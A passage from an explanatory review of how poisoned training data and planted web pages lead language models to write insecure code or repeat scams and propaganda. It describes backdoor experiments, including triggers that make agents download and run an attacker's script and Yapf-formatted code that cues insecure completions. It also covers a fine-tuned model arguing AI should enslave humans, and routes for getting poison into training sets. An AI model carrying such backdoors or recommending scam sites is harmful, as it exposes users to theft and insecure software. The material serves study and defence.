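Neither experiment changed the pretraining data. DeepSeek had already trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens, mostly code, which Improta and colleagues couldn't inspect. The remaining 2,800 security problems may come from that earlier training or from the model's own mistakes. To find out, someone would have to pretrain two models from scratch, one with the flawed code and one without, and attack the programs they write.

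### Models that also learned the safe form

Vero and colleagues repeated their BaxBench tests with a general reminder to follow good security practice. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, produced considerably more secure programs, but the other models didn't improve significantly. For some services, including the message board, most programs were insecure without the reminder and almost all were secure with it.

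A model that prevents SQL injection after a reminder to write secure code must have already learned how, because the reminder names no flaw and gives no code. This rules out the simplest version of the contamination theory, in which models write insecure code because they have seen nothing else.

A model's insecure code could come from its training data even if the model writes safer code when a request mentions security. A model can learn both the secure and insecure forms and use the insecure one by default because it is more common in ordinary code. The word "security" makes a request resemble documents in which programmers discuss attacks, where the secure form is presumably more common.

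Giving models a list of the exact flaws to avoid produced the highest rates of secure code in BaxBench, but it also tended to reduce the number of programs that worked. Protection adds code and makes new mistakes possible. Among working programs, the secure ones were 5.9% longer on average, and secure calculators were 15.1% longer. The easiest way to build a calculator is to let the programming language evaluate whatever the user types, but this also lets the user run malicious code on the server. A model might choose this method simply because it takes less code.

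Other results also point to causes besides flawed data. In BaxBench, models wrote a higher share of vulnerable programs when they used less popular languages and frameworks. They have presumably seen less code for these, so the problem may be too little data rather than bad data. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never prevented a flaw that depended on an unstated rule. For example, if nobody specifies who may delete a record, the model has to guess, even if all its training data was secure.

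Reviewing finished code can also draw out what a model has learned. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) reports that Copilot's chat assistant could fix some of the flaws in code Copilot had written.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked current agents to review their own vulnerable code. The agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. The test included only vulnerable code, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents would report flaws in sound code.

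### Insecure code in the user's own project

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy flaws from the project they are working on. Such copying is closer to retrieval than to recall, because the agent reads the flawed code while working on the request.

The team chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and in the other, that check was missing or weaker. The agents were Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the open model GLM 5.3.

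The rate of secure code was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. Training data can't explain this gap, because the same model did the same task in both versions. When the team asked the agents why they had written the vulnerable code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable by itself, but these explanations are consistent with the experiment.

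Instructions to follow the project's existing style made the agents copy more flaws. General security reminders and warnings about the existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web service next to existing ones. Insecure existing services lowered the rate of working, secure programs by an average of 3.4 points compared with a project that had no other services. Flaws in a project therefore matter most when the agent is filling a gap in similar code. BaxBench tasks start without existing code, so the flaws in those programs come from the model itself, through either recall or composition.

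It is usually impossible to tell whether a model learned a flaw from insecure code in its training data or produced it independently. The test with "vegetative electron microscopy" worked because a model is unlikely to invent that phrase. But any model that can write a database query and join two strings can write code vulnerable to SQL injection without having seen an example, so finding this flaw in a single program is almost no evidence of where it came from.

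Copying within projects could also add more flawed code to later training sets. If an agent repeats a flaw from an existing file and the developer publishes the result, a crawler will find two flawed files instead of one. Nobody has measured how much of the insecure code in current training sets came from models this way.

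## Experiments that plant bad data in training

Researchers who plant bad data in a training set know exactly what the model could have learned from it. They usually train two models the same way, except that one model's data includes the planted documents. If only that model gives the harmful answer, and does so reliably, the planted documents caused it. Improta and colleagues applied the same logic in reverse by removing flawed functions from a training set.

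A planting experiment shows that bad data can cause a bad answer, which an audit of a finished model can't establish because the auditor doesn't know what the model would have written after training on clean data. But the experiment doesn't show that bad data caused any particular answer from ChatGPT or Claude, and its result depends heavily on what the researchers planted and how much.

In many of these experiments, researchers install a backdoor so that they can also compare the same model's answers to the same request with and without the trigger.

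### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random gibberish. A model that learned this backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

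The team measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token. Perplexity is much higher for gibberish than for ordinary prose, and a rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. By the end of training, 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200 in every size of model, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

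The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the data for a model with 600 million weights, trained on the usual 12 billion tokens. Their share of the largest models' training data was less than a twentieth of that, yet they worked about as well.

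In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For the largest models here, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length. If the number needed stays near 250 however large the training set is, a larger set doesn't protect the model, and it gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may help explain why so much clean text doesn't outweigh the poison. The trigger probably matters too, because no clean document contains it. However large the training set is, only gibberish ever follows the trigger, which is the case q = 1 again.

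A scammer who writes documentation for Ferrymarket's nonexistent interface has the same advantage. Someone who wants models to recommend an insecure function for a common task lacks that advantage, because the training data also contains everyone else's code for that task. The number of planted files needed would probably grow with the amount of that code. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant any bad advice an attacker chooses.

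The backdoor is also mostly a nuisance. It makes a model useless when the trigger appears, but it doesn't produce plausible code with a security flaw or send money to a thief. The 72 models had only been through pretraining, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

A related test suggests that a backdoor can gradually fade if training continues on clean text alone. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. How fast the backdoor weakened during the later clean training depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no firm conclusion about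 why.

The team also tried a more harmful attack, poisoning fine-tuning data so that a Llama model with 8 billion weights refused dangerous requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. An attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which is much harder to get than control of a web page.

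### A planted command for agents

Backdoors become more dangerous when a model can act on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. Their backdoor made an agent write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed command.

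The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. In the paper, 0.0005% of the data is 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000, or 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document result. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training, learning first from examples of good answers, then from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for completing command-line tasks.

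Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker's help.

They also wrote the poisoned data in two forms. One was sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other was ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, which stated that the trigger calls for the command.

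The ordinary documents worked far better than the sample conversations. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests after training on the documents, compared with 3.2% after training on the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned pattern of reply but not a learned "fact". If so, the thieves behind solanaapis happened to use an effective method when they published documentation.

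The table gives the results for ordinary documents after all the post-training.

| Trigger | Weights | Requests with the command in at least one of 32 attempts | Share of all attempts with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
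| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The abstract's figure of roughly 92% comes from the more generous measure. The researchers reasonably argue that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to succeed, but for a user who makes a single request, the relevant figure is 50.9%. The results also varied a lot between training runs. In the three runs of the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, the first measure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

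Post-training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model. The first measure was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The training data clearly caused the behaviour, since models trained without the poisoned data never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts at tasks with no trigger.

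It is less clear that the file path is a much better trigger than the rare string. The requests with a file path were for setup tasks, which can naturally involve downloading a script. The requests with the rare string were for unrelated tasks, because the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. The team tested the poisoned models without a trigger on general command-line tasks and on the rare-string tasks with the string removed. Testing setup requests with another company's name in the path would have shown how much of the 92.7% depended on the word "anthropic".

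Smaller doses had much less effect. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the first measure fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at a tenth of it. It was 1.4% with 2,500 documents, a slight rise that the researchers attribute to chance. So even ten times as many documents as in Souly and colleagues' result produced this backdoor only weakly. All three sizes of model trained on the same amount of text, so the study doesn't show whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters more for a behaviour like this.

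The backdoor grew stronger with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though that is a long extrapolation from models with 4 billion weights. They planted a fixed command, and they caution that code with a flaw tailored to each project may be harder to plant. This limitation matters less for scam addresses, which are also fixed strings.

### Insecure code on cue

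Researchers have been planting insecure code in the training data of code-completion models since at least 2021. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early attacks. Schuster and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2 to suggest a weak form of encryption, but the model suggested it whenever a program used encryption, which made the attack easier to notice. TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2024) hid the insecure code in the descriptive comments of the planted files, where a check of the working code would miss it. CodeBreaker (Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to disguise the code so that static analysers wouldn't flag it.

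In Tran and colleagues' own attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a safe coding assistant, which a developer then has to choose to download. The attacker plants no data on the web, so the experiment shows what hidden behavior a model from an unknown publisher could have, but not what a malicious web page could do to a model that a large company trains.

The trigger is the formatting of the developer's code. Many software projects use a program that standardizes spaces and line breaks, and the team chose the style of one called Yapf. Anyone who uses Yapf sets off the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

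For each of five types of flaw, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model on 13,638 to 32,706 examples, about half of them insecure. They then had the models complete real Python programs in which the flaw was possible, and checked the results with the static analyser CodeQL. The table shows how often the completed programs contained the flaw.

| Flaw | Original model, Yapf layout | Poisoned model, no Yapf layout | Poisoned model, Yapf layout |
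|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to check input | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 3.5% | 5.4% | 64.8% |
| Injection of operating-system commands | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser) | 0.3% | 9.5% | 95.2% |
| SQL injection | 4.2% | 1.1% | 35.3% |

A model can therefore learn to write plausible insecure code on cue, which the gibberish experiment did not establish. However, these models saw thousands of chosen examples in a short final stage of training, whereas a web attacker's files would be scattered through trillions of tokens.

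Instructions to avoid the exact flaw barely changed the results, but in BaxBench even general security reminders helped the reasoning models. A reminder may help a model that writes insecure code by habit, but it doesn't remove the particular condition under which a backdoored model has learned to write such code.

More training on clean data didn't help much either. The team fine-tuned a smaller poisoned model, with 7 billion weights, on 8,000 secure programs. On the team's generated test programs, it still wrote insecure code 60% to 98% of the time when the Yapf layout was present. The fine-tuning also made the version trained to allow injection of operating-system commands less safe in ordinary use, raising its rate of insecure code without that layout from 22% to 42%.

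Tran and colleagues used the same analyser to select the training examples and to grade the output, as Improta and colleagues did with Semgrep, so the rates may overstate how exploitable the code is. The poisoned models also got worse at ordinary programming, solving 73.8% to 82.9% of a standard set of exercises, compared with 85.4% for the original model. A careful user might notice the drop but would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

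Training on insecure code can also affect what a model does outside programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers that didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile replies about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some replies argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone can't explain it. Every answer in the original training set was insecure, which is far from true of public code, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary contamination has this effect.

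### False claims without a trigger

To mislead ordinary users, planted text has to change what a model says about a subject in general, because someone asking about a vaccine won't type an attacker's secret phrase.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poison, then post-trained them on clean data. Besides testing three backdoors, they poisoned one group of models with conversations that favoured one brand over another or stated something false, for example that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, these models were still biased towards the planted answers.

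Two of the three backdoors also survived post-training. One made a model produce gibberish, and the other made it repeat private text from its prompt. The third was meant to make models obey dangerous requests, but post-training removed it. The team tested only the gibberish backdoor with smaller amounts of poisoned data, and it survived even when that data made up 0.001% of the total.

A more recent experiment found that planted preferences mostly fade. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences that differed only in which name they favoured. A model with no preference would favour the planted name about half the time.

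After pretraining with 0.1% poison, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the planted name 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had gone. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect.

The two studies got different results on how well planted opinions last. It isn't clear why, though they used different planted text and different post-training. Both compared the probabilities a model assigned to two prepared sentences. This test is more sensitive than reading the model's answers, so it may detect changes too small to alter the advice a user sees.

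In the best-known study of harmful advice, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that the poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content. They used a model to write the 2,000 planted articles for five dollars.

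The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the tests that developers commonly use for medical models. This is the study's most worrying result, because a hospital that relied on those tests would not detect the poisoning. It isn't surprising, because a general medical exam has few questions about any one subject, so a model can give false answers about vaccines and still get nearly the same score. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data.

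The increase of 4.8% is small, considering that Souly and colleagues used an eighth as many documents and got a backdoor that worked in every model. One likely reason for the difference is that a huge amount of accurate writing about vaccines counteracted the planted articles, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

No one seems to have run the experiment closest to the Solana theft. Researchers would plant in pretraining data documentation that gives a false address for an invented service, put the model through normal post-training, and then ask it for code that uses the service. Varying the number of fake pages and adding some honest ones would show when the model stops using the false address. The researchers would also need a model trained without the planted pages to measure how often a model guesses that address.

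### Getting text into a training set

In all these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training set. An attacker on the web has to publish it where a crawler will find it, and it then has to get past the developer's filters.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed two ways to plant bad data in training sets. One uses public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, so users have to download the content themselves. Some of the domains have expired by then, and users download whatever a new owner has put there.

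An attacker can also plant false text through Wikipedia. Developers often train on full copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the false version into the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

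Zhang and colleagues used that estimate to argue that a dose of 0.1% is realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for an early version of the open model OLMo, so an attacker who could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia could have poisoned nearly 0.3% of the total. Newer training sets are much larger, and Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's training set. That share would rule out a dose of 0.1% through Wikipedia alone, but it would hardly hinder an attack that needs 250 documents, because 6.5% of the English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles.

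Graf and colleagues studied a more ordinary route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in their stored copies with planted text and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Olmo 3's data. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. The chance that a randomly chosen page would carry the poison into the training set was therefore

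0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, which an attacker can see in advance. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. This estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which would block the comment on many sites.

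The filters did little to block planted text. They keep or remove whole pages, and most of the pages they removed would have failed anyway. Only 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments, compared with 5.5% with planted text. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because a browser loads them separately, so their text never appears in the pages that Common Crawl stores.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the text planted for a gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting might therefore stop the attack in the 250-document result but still let through a well-written page with a thief's address.

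These figures come from one set of public tools, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. Nobody has publicly carried out the whole attack, from a comment on a live website to a bad answer from a commercial model. Doing so without the consent of the website and the developer would be unethical, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence about whether the attack would work.

Some activists are also trying to feed bad data to web crawlers. Nepenthes, a free program released in 2025, traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages and can fill those pages with meaningless text. Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, asks website owners to feed crawlers code with subtle errors. There seems to be no published evidence that either has changed a deployed model's answers.

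Meaningless text and code with small errors may both have little effect. Developers' filters look for unnatural text, so they should catch much of the meaningless text. Code with small errors is more likely to get through, but the 250-document result doesn't apply to it. That result depended on one trigger that always led to the same kind of output, and scattered errors have no such pattern. Krestnikov's largest model was also the least affected by random errors.

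The activists' code would also add to the large amount of accidentally faulty code that already exists, and models trained on public code can still write working programs.

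## Scam and faulty content reached through web search and documents

Text planted on the web can change an assistant's answer if a web search finds it, even if the text was never in any training set. The best-measured cases are consumer scams, in which an assistant sends someone to a fake shop, login page or phone number.

### From a page to an answer

In 2025, Netcraft asked the AI search service Perplexity for the address of Wells Fargo's login page. The top result was a phishing page, as Techlicious also noted. Somebody had built it with Google Sites, a free service, and put "wells-fargologins" in the address. The bank's real site was further down in the results.

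For this to happen, the scammer had to publish a page with words a customer would search for, and a crawler had to add it to a search index. Perplexity's search then had to rank the page highly enough to pass it to the model.

A customer who found the page without Perplexity might have wondered why a large bank would use free web hosting. Perplexity presented the link as the answer to the question, which makes a user less likely to look closely at the address.

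A telephone number gives the user even less to check. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out that the user may never open the page the number came from. The chatbot's answer may also merge several pages of very different quality into one statement.

### Fake shops

The most detailed test of shopping advice comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands against imitators. The Verge reported the results in November 2026, and Clubic's *Chatbots IA* describes the method. In September, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, mostly of clothes, cosmetics, food supplements and furniture. It collected three answers from each chatbot to every question, 6,795 in all, and examined the 4,437 websites in them, including their redirects, security certificates and prices.

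Podqi called a site risky if it imitated a brand, sold counterfeits or was dead. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in 9% of answers overall. Podqi's analysts couldn't explain why the rates differed between chatbots.

Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% included a warning. ChatGPT included a warning in 24% of its answers with a risky site, and Perplexity in 2%. Even so, about 6% of all ChatGPT answers showed a risky site without a warning, which is more than the 4% of Gemini answers that showed a risky site at all.

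Some of the warnings were too general to help. ChatGPT told a shopper that discount marketplaces were full of Birkenstock copies, but cited the dead domain birkenstockonsales[.]com as a source.

The 9% figure overstates the immediate danger. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that 351 of the 718 risky domains were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A dead domain can't be used to take money until someone buys it and sets up a shop, so the share of answers that showed a working fake shop is probably well below 9%.

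The dead domains also make it harder to tell how the addresses reached the answers, because a search can't fetch a live page from them. The assistant may have read an old copy of the site in an index, or another page that still linked to it. The model may instead have recalled the address or made it up.

Podqi found risky sites most often, in 16% of answers, when it asked chatbots about a brand's regional websites or deliveries abroad. The chatbots gave risky regional sites for about 40 brands that had no regional shop. A missing regional shop is a data void, like Ferrymarket's missing interface, and a counterfeiter can fill it with a domain that adds "france" to the brand's name. Of the risky sites in answers about regional shops, 36% had a country ending or a region's name in their domain.

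The simpler question of where to buy a brand produced risky sites in only 6% of answers, but just one of those 82 risky answers contained a warning. Answers about large brands included risky sites about half as often as answers about small ones, and only 4 of the 125 risky answers about large brands contained a warning.

Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports one case in which Perplexity gave the wrong site as the official shop of the clothing label Stüssy and recommended it for guaranteed authentic goods. A spokesman replied that Perplexity was consistently the most accurate AI in research tests but didn't explain the Stüssy answer.

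Podqi benefits from alarming results, and one of the tested brands, Madhappy, is its client. Podqi chose the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and wrote the questions. An AI model classified the websites, and Podqi used a different model in each of the two rounds. The rates describe this set of questions and can't be applied to everyday shopping.

Perplexity also did worst in other tests, but the error rates differ. In July, the company Searchable asked the same three chatbots more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Perplexity gave a dead link, a copy or the wrong business in 10% of cases, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%, according to Infobae.

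In June, Netcraft tested web-searching assistants and found malicious links in 1.7% of answers. One would expect a lower rate than Podqi's, because Netcraft counted only live malicious sites and asked about some of the world's largest banks and shops, which have plenty of genuine pages. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links, of which 0.28% were malicious, so a bad answer had on average about one malicious link among several harmless ones. The harmless links do little to protect users if the malicious one comes first, as it did when Microsoft's Copilot linked to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

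Netcraft says the danger has shifted since 2025 from web addresses that models invent to live scams that they retrieve. Its tests can't establish this trend, because the 2025 figures came from models without web search and the 2026 figures came from assistants that search.

In June 2026, Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams, found clones of real shops' websites in ChatGPT's answers. Two imitated the shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley, and TechSpot reports that another copied Dunelm, which sells home furnishings. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole buyers' payment details.

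*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the original websites as defunct. If Russell & Bromley's site was defunct, the clones had less genuine material to compete with in a search.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measured. One exception is *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, for which the consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to each of six AI tools and found inaccurate and risky advice. But the questions covered subjects such as money, health and travel rights, so the results provide little evidence about fake shops.

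### False telephone numbers

In September 2026, researchers at Vigilance Security described a campaign they call Dark Sourcery. Scammers post false customer-service numbers for well-known companies on forums, social networks and review pages, and in PDF files on university and government websites. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that thousands of new posts appear every day. The scammers insert emojis and unusual characters into the numbers to get past filters, but AI systems can still read them.

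According to The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026), scammers hack into respectable websites and publish such PDF files, which search engines can find but the sites' administrators are unlikely to notice. The false number then appears to come from a university or a museum.

Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that when the Vigilance researchers called some of the numbers, the people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to payment card details. Others charge far more than the official fees for services the company really offers.

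The report's best-known figure is 374 targeted brands, among them Delta, Lufthansa and Chase. IlSoftware.it cautions that this is the security firm's own count. The figure covers brands whose names scammers have used, and chatbots may not have given out a false phone number for every one. The researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts or links, but nobody knows how many people those pages have misled.

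It can be hard to link even a documented fraud to AI. The Points Guy reports that Marcia Hannon called a number Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines after the airline changed one of her group's flights. She signed an authorisation form, and a merchant she had never heard of charged her card $4,500. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious. The number may have come from an ordinary search result rather than an AI summary.

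Even a famous company can leave a data void about how to reach it, which helps explain why scammers can compete with a large airline for its customers. In her case, the telephone number on her tickets was disconnected, the website's chat had 47 people ahead of her, and she could find no other contact details.

A Google spokesperson had said in February 2026 that the company's spam protections were very effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to Фокус's *Никогда не спрашивайте у ИИ эту информацию*. When the Vigilance team reported its findings, Google replied, without disputing them, that its programme of paying for reports of security flaws didn't cover misleading AI-generated information.

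OpenAI closed the team's report as "not reproducible", on the grounds that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, but this makes a failed attempt to reproduce an error weak evidence that it has gone away. If a chatbot gives a false number in 5% of its answers, the chance that ten repeated questions all miss it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

An error would be serious even if it affected only one caller in twenty. The researchers' documented examples can't show how often the error occurs. To measure that, someone would have to ask the same questions hundreds of times and count the false phone numbers.

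### Tests with one planted page

Researchers can measure the effect of a false page more directly by planting it themselves. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an experiment in which the marketing agency Fractl put an invented company into simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the company in 94% to 100% of runs. Because the company didn't exist, the recommendations almost certainly came from the search results. Unlike Fractl, a real scammer would first have to get a page to rank.

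In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a page on his own website that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Netcraft reports that several major search engines repeated the claim. Probably no one else had compared journalists on this skill, so no other pages competed with his.

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, tested how models answer when a false article on Medium conflicts with a brand's official FAQ. The brand had little presence online. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the article over the FAQ, repeating its false founder name and false location. Another model repeated none of the false claims, but it never used the brand's own pages either.

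This result is a problem for Golebiewski and boyd's advice to fill data voids with good content, because the brand had published the correct answers and the models still gave more weight to one Medium article. The article looked like an investigation, so the models may have treated it as more independent than a company's account of itself. Preferring independent sources would often be sensible when a shopper asks whether a business is honest.

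Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search rankings. Designing text for AI retrieval, for example by filling it with rewordings of likely questions, doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

If the starting rate was the 0.22% that got past the filters, doubling it gives only 0.44%, but that would still be 44 successes for every 10,000 pages. The scammers in Dark Sourcery have tens of thousands of pages.

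### Files that coding agents read

A shopper can still decide not to pay, but a coding agent may act on a bad instruction before anyone reads it. Even genuine documentation can mislead the agent if it contains a mistake, such as the unclaimed package name in MikroORM's instructions.

An August 2026 study checked llms.txt files, the guides that website owners write for models, across 6,214 domains. It found 120 files that mistakenly pointed to unclaimed packages or domains, affecting at most about 2% of the domains studied. The researchers showed that the danger was real by publishing test packages, which agents installed.

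These files create the same opportunity for an attacker as slopsquatting, but a model does not have to invent a name. The website's owner may have made a typo or let a domain lapse.

Deliberate attacks can also reach real projects through agents. The security company ReversingLabs described a campaign called PromptMink. The campaign's package entered a real project through a commit (a recorded code change) that listed Claude as co-author.

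The co-author label is evidence that Claude helped with the change, but it doesn't show who chose the package or why. Claude may have found the package during a search, as ChatGPT probably found the false address in the Solana theft, or the developer may have asked for the package by name. A record of the developer's requests and the pages Claude read would show which explanation is right.

### Why chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims

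The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian disinformation. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots repeat its claims because it publishes so much or because nobody else has written about the same subjects.

Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* treats findings from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, as evidence that propagandists are manipulating chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls the technique "LLM grooming". Its definition, quoted in Mind Matters, covers false stories that people mass-produce and duplicate online to influence what language models write.

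A 2025 study in the *HKS Misinformation Review* argues that chatbots cite pages from the Pravda network when a search for an obscure claim finds few good sources, and that the network's enormous output has little to do with it.

NewsGuard's audits show that chatbots have often repeated Russian disinformation. In July 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated claims linked to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. They treated propaganda sites such as the "Boston Times" as local newspapers.

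But a high rate doesn't show why the chatbots were wrong. If an auditor starts from a false claim already in circulation, propagandists will have covered it heavily. If the claim is also new or obscure, few reliable outlets will have covered it. We would then expect chatbots to do badly whether the cause is the propaganda or the lack of reliable coverage.

If the number of false pages matters most, 100 copies of a claim should mislead chatbots much more often than one, even when the amount of honest coverage stays the same. If missing sources matter most, the first copy should cause most of the errors, and one accurate article should prevent many of them. Researchers could test this by inventing harmless claims, publishing either one page or 100 about each, and adding an accurate article for half of the claims.

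Existing experiments cover parts of that design. Guerra and colleagues used only one page for each data void, and the hot-dog claim also needed only one, so a false claim doesn't need many copies when no other page competes with it. The Ahrefs test shows that models don't always follow an honest page over a false one, but it also used a single false article, so none of these tests measured the effect of extra copies.

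Publishing many pages could still help a propagandist in two ways. A network that publishes constantly is more likely to have the first page on a new subject. Copies on several websites may also look like independent confirmation, which is apparently why the scammers described in Dark Sourcery post the same telephone number in many places.

The number of copies of a claim probably matters more in training than in search. An assistant reads only a few pages for each answer, so the thousandth copy will rarely make a difference. In training, every copy that remains after duplicates are removed makes the claim more frequent in the data. The Pravda network could therefore influence what future models learn even if it has little effect on search outside topics that few other sources cover.

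More recent results fit poorly with the simple theory that flooding the web with false stories makes chatbots repeat them. In August 2026, NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, although some AI summaries above search results called for more caution.

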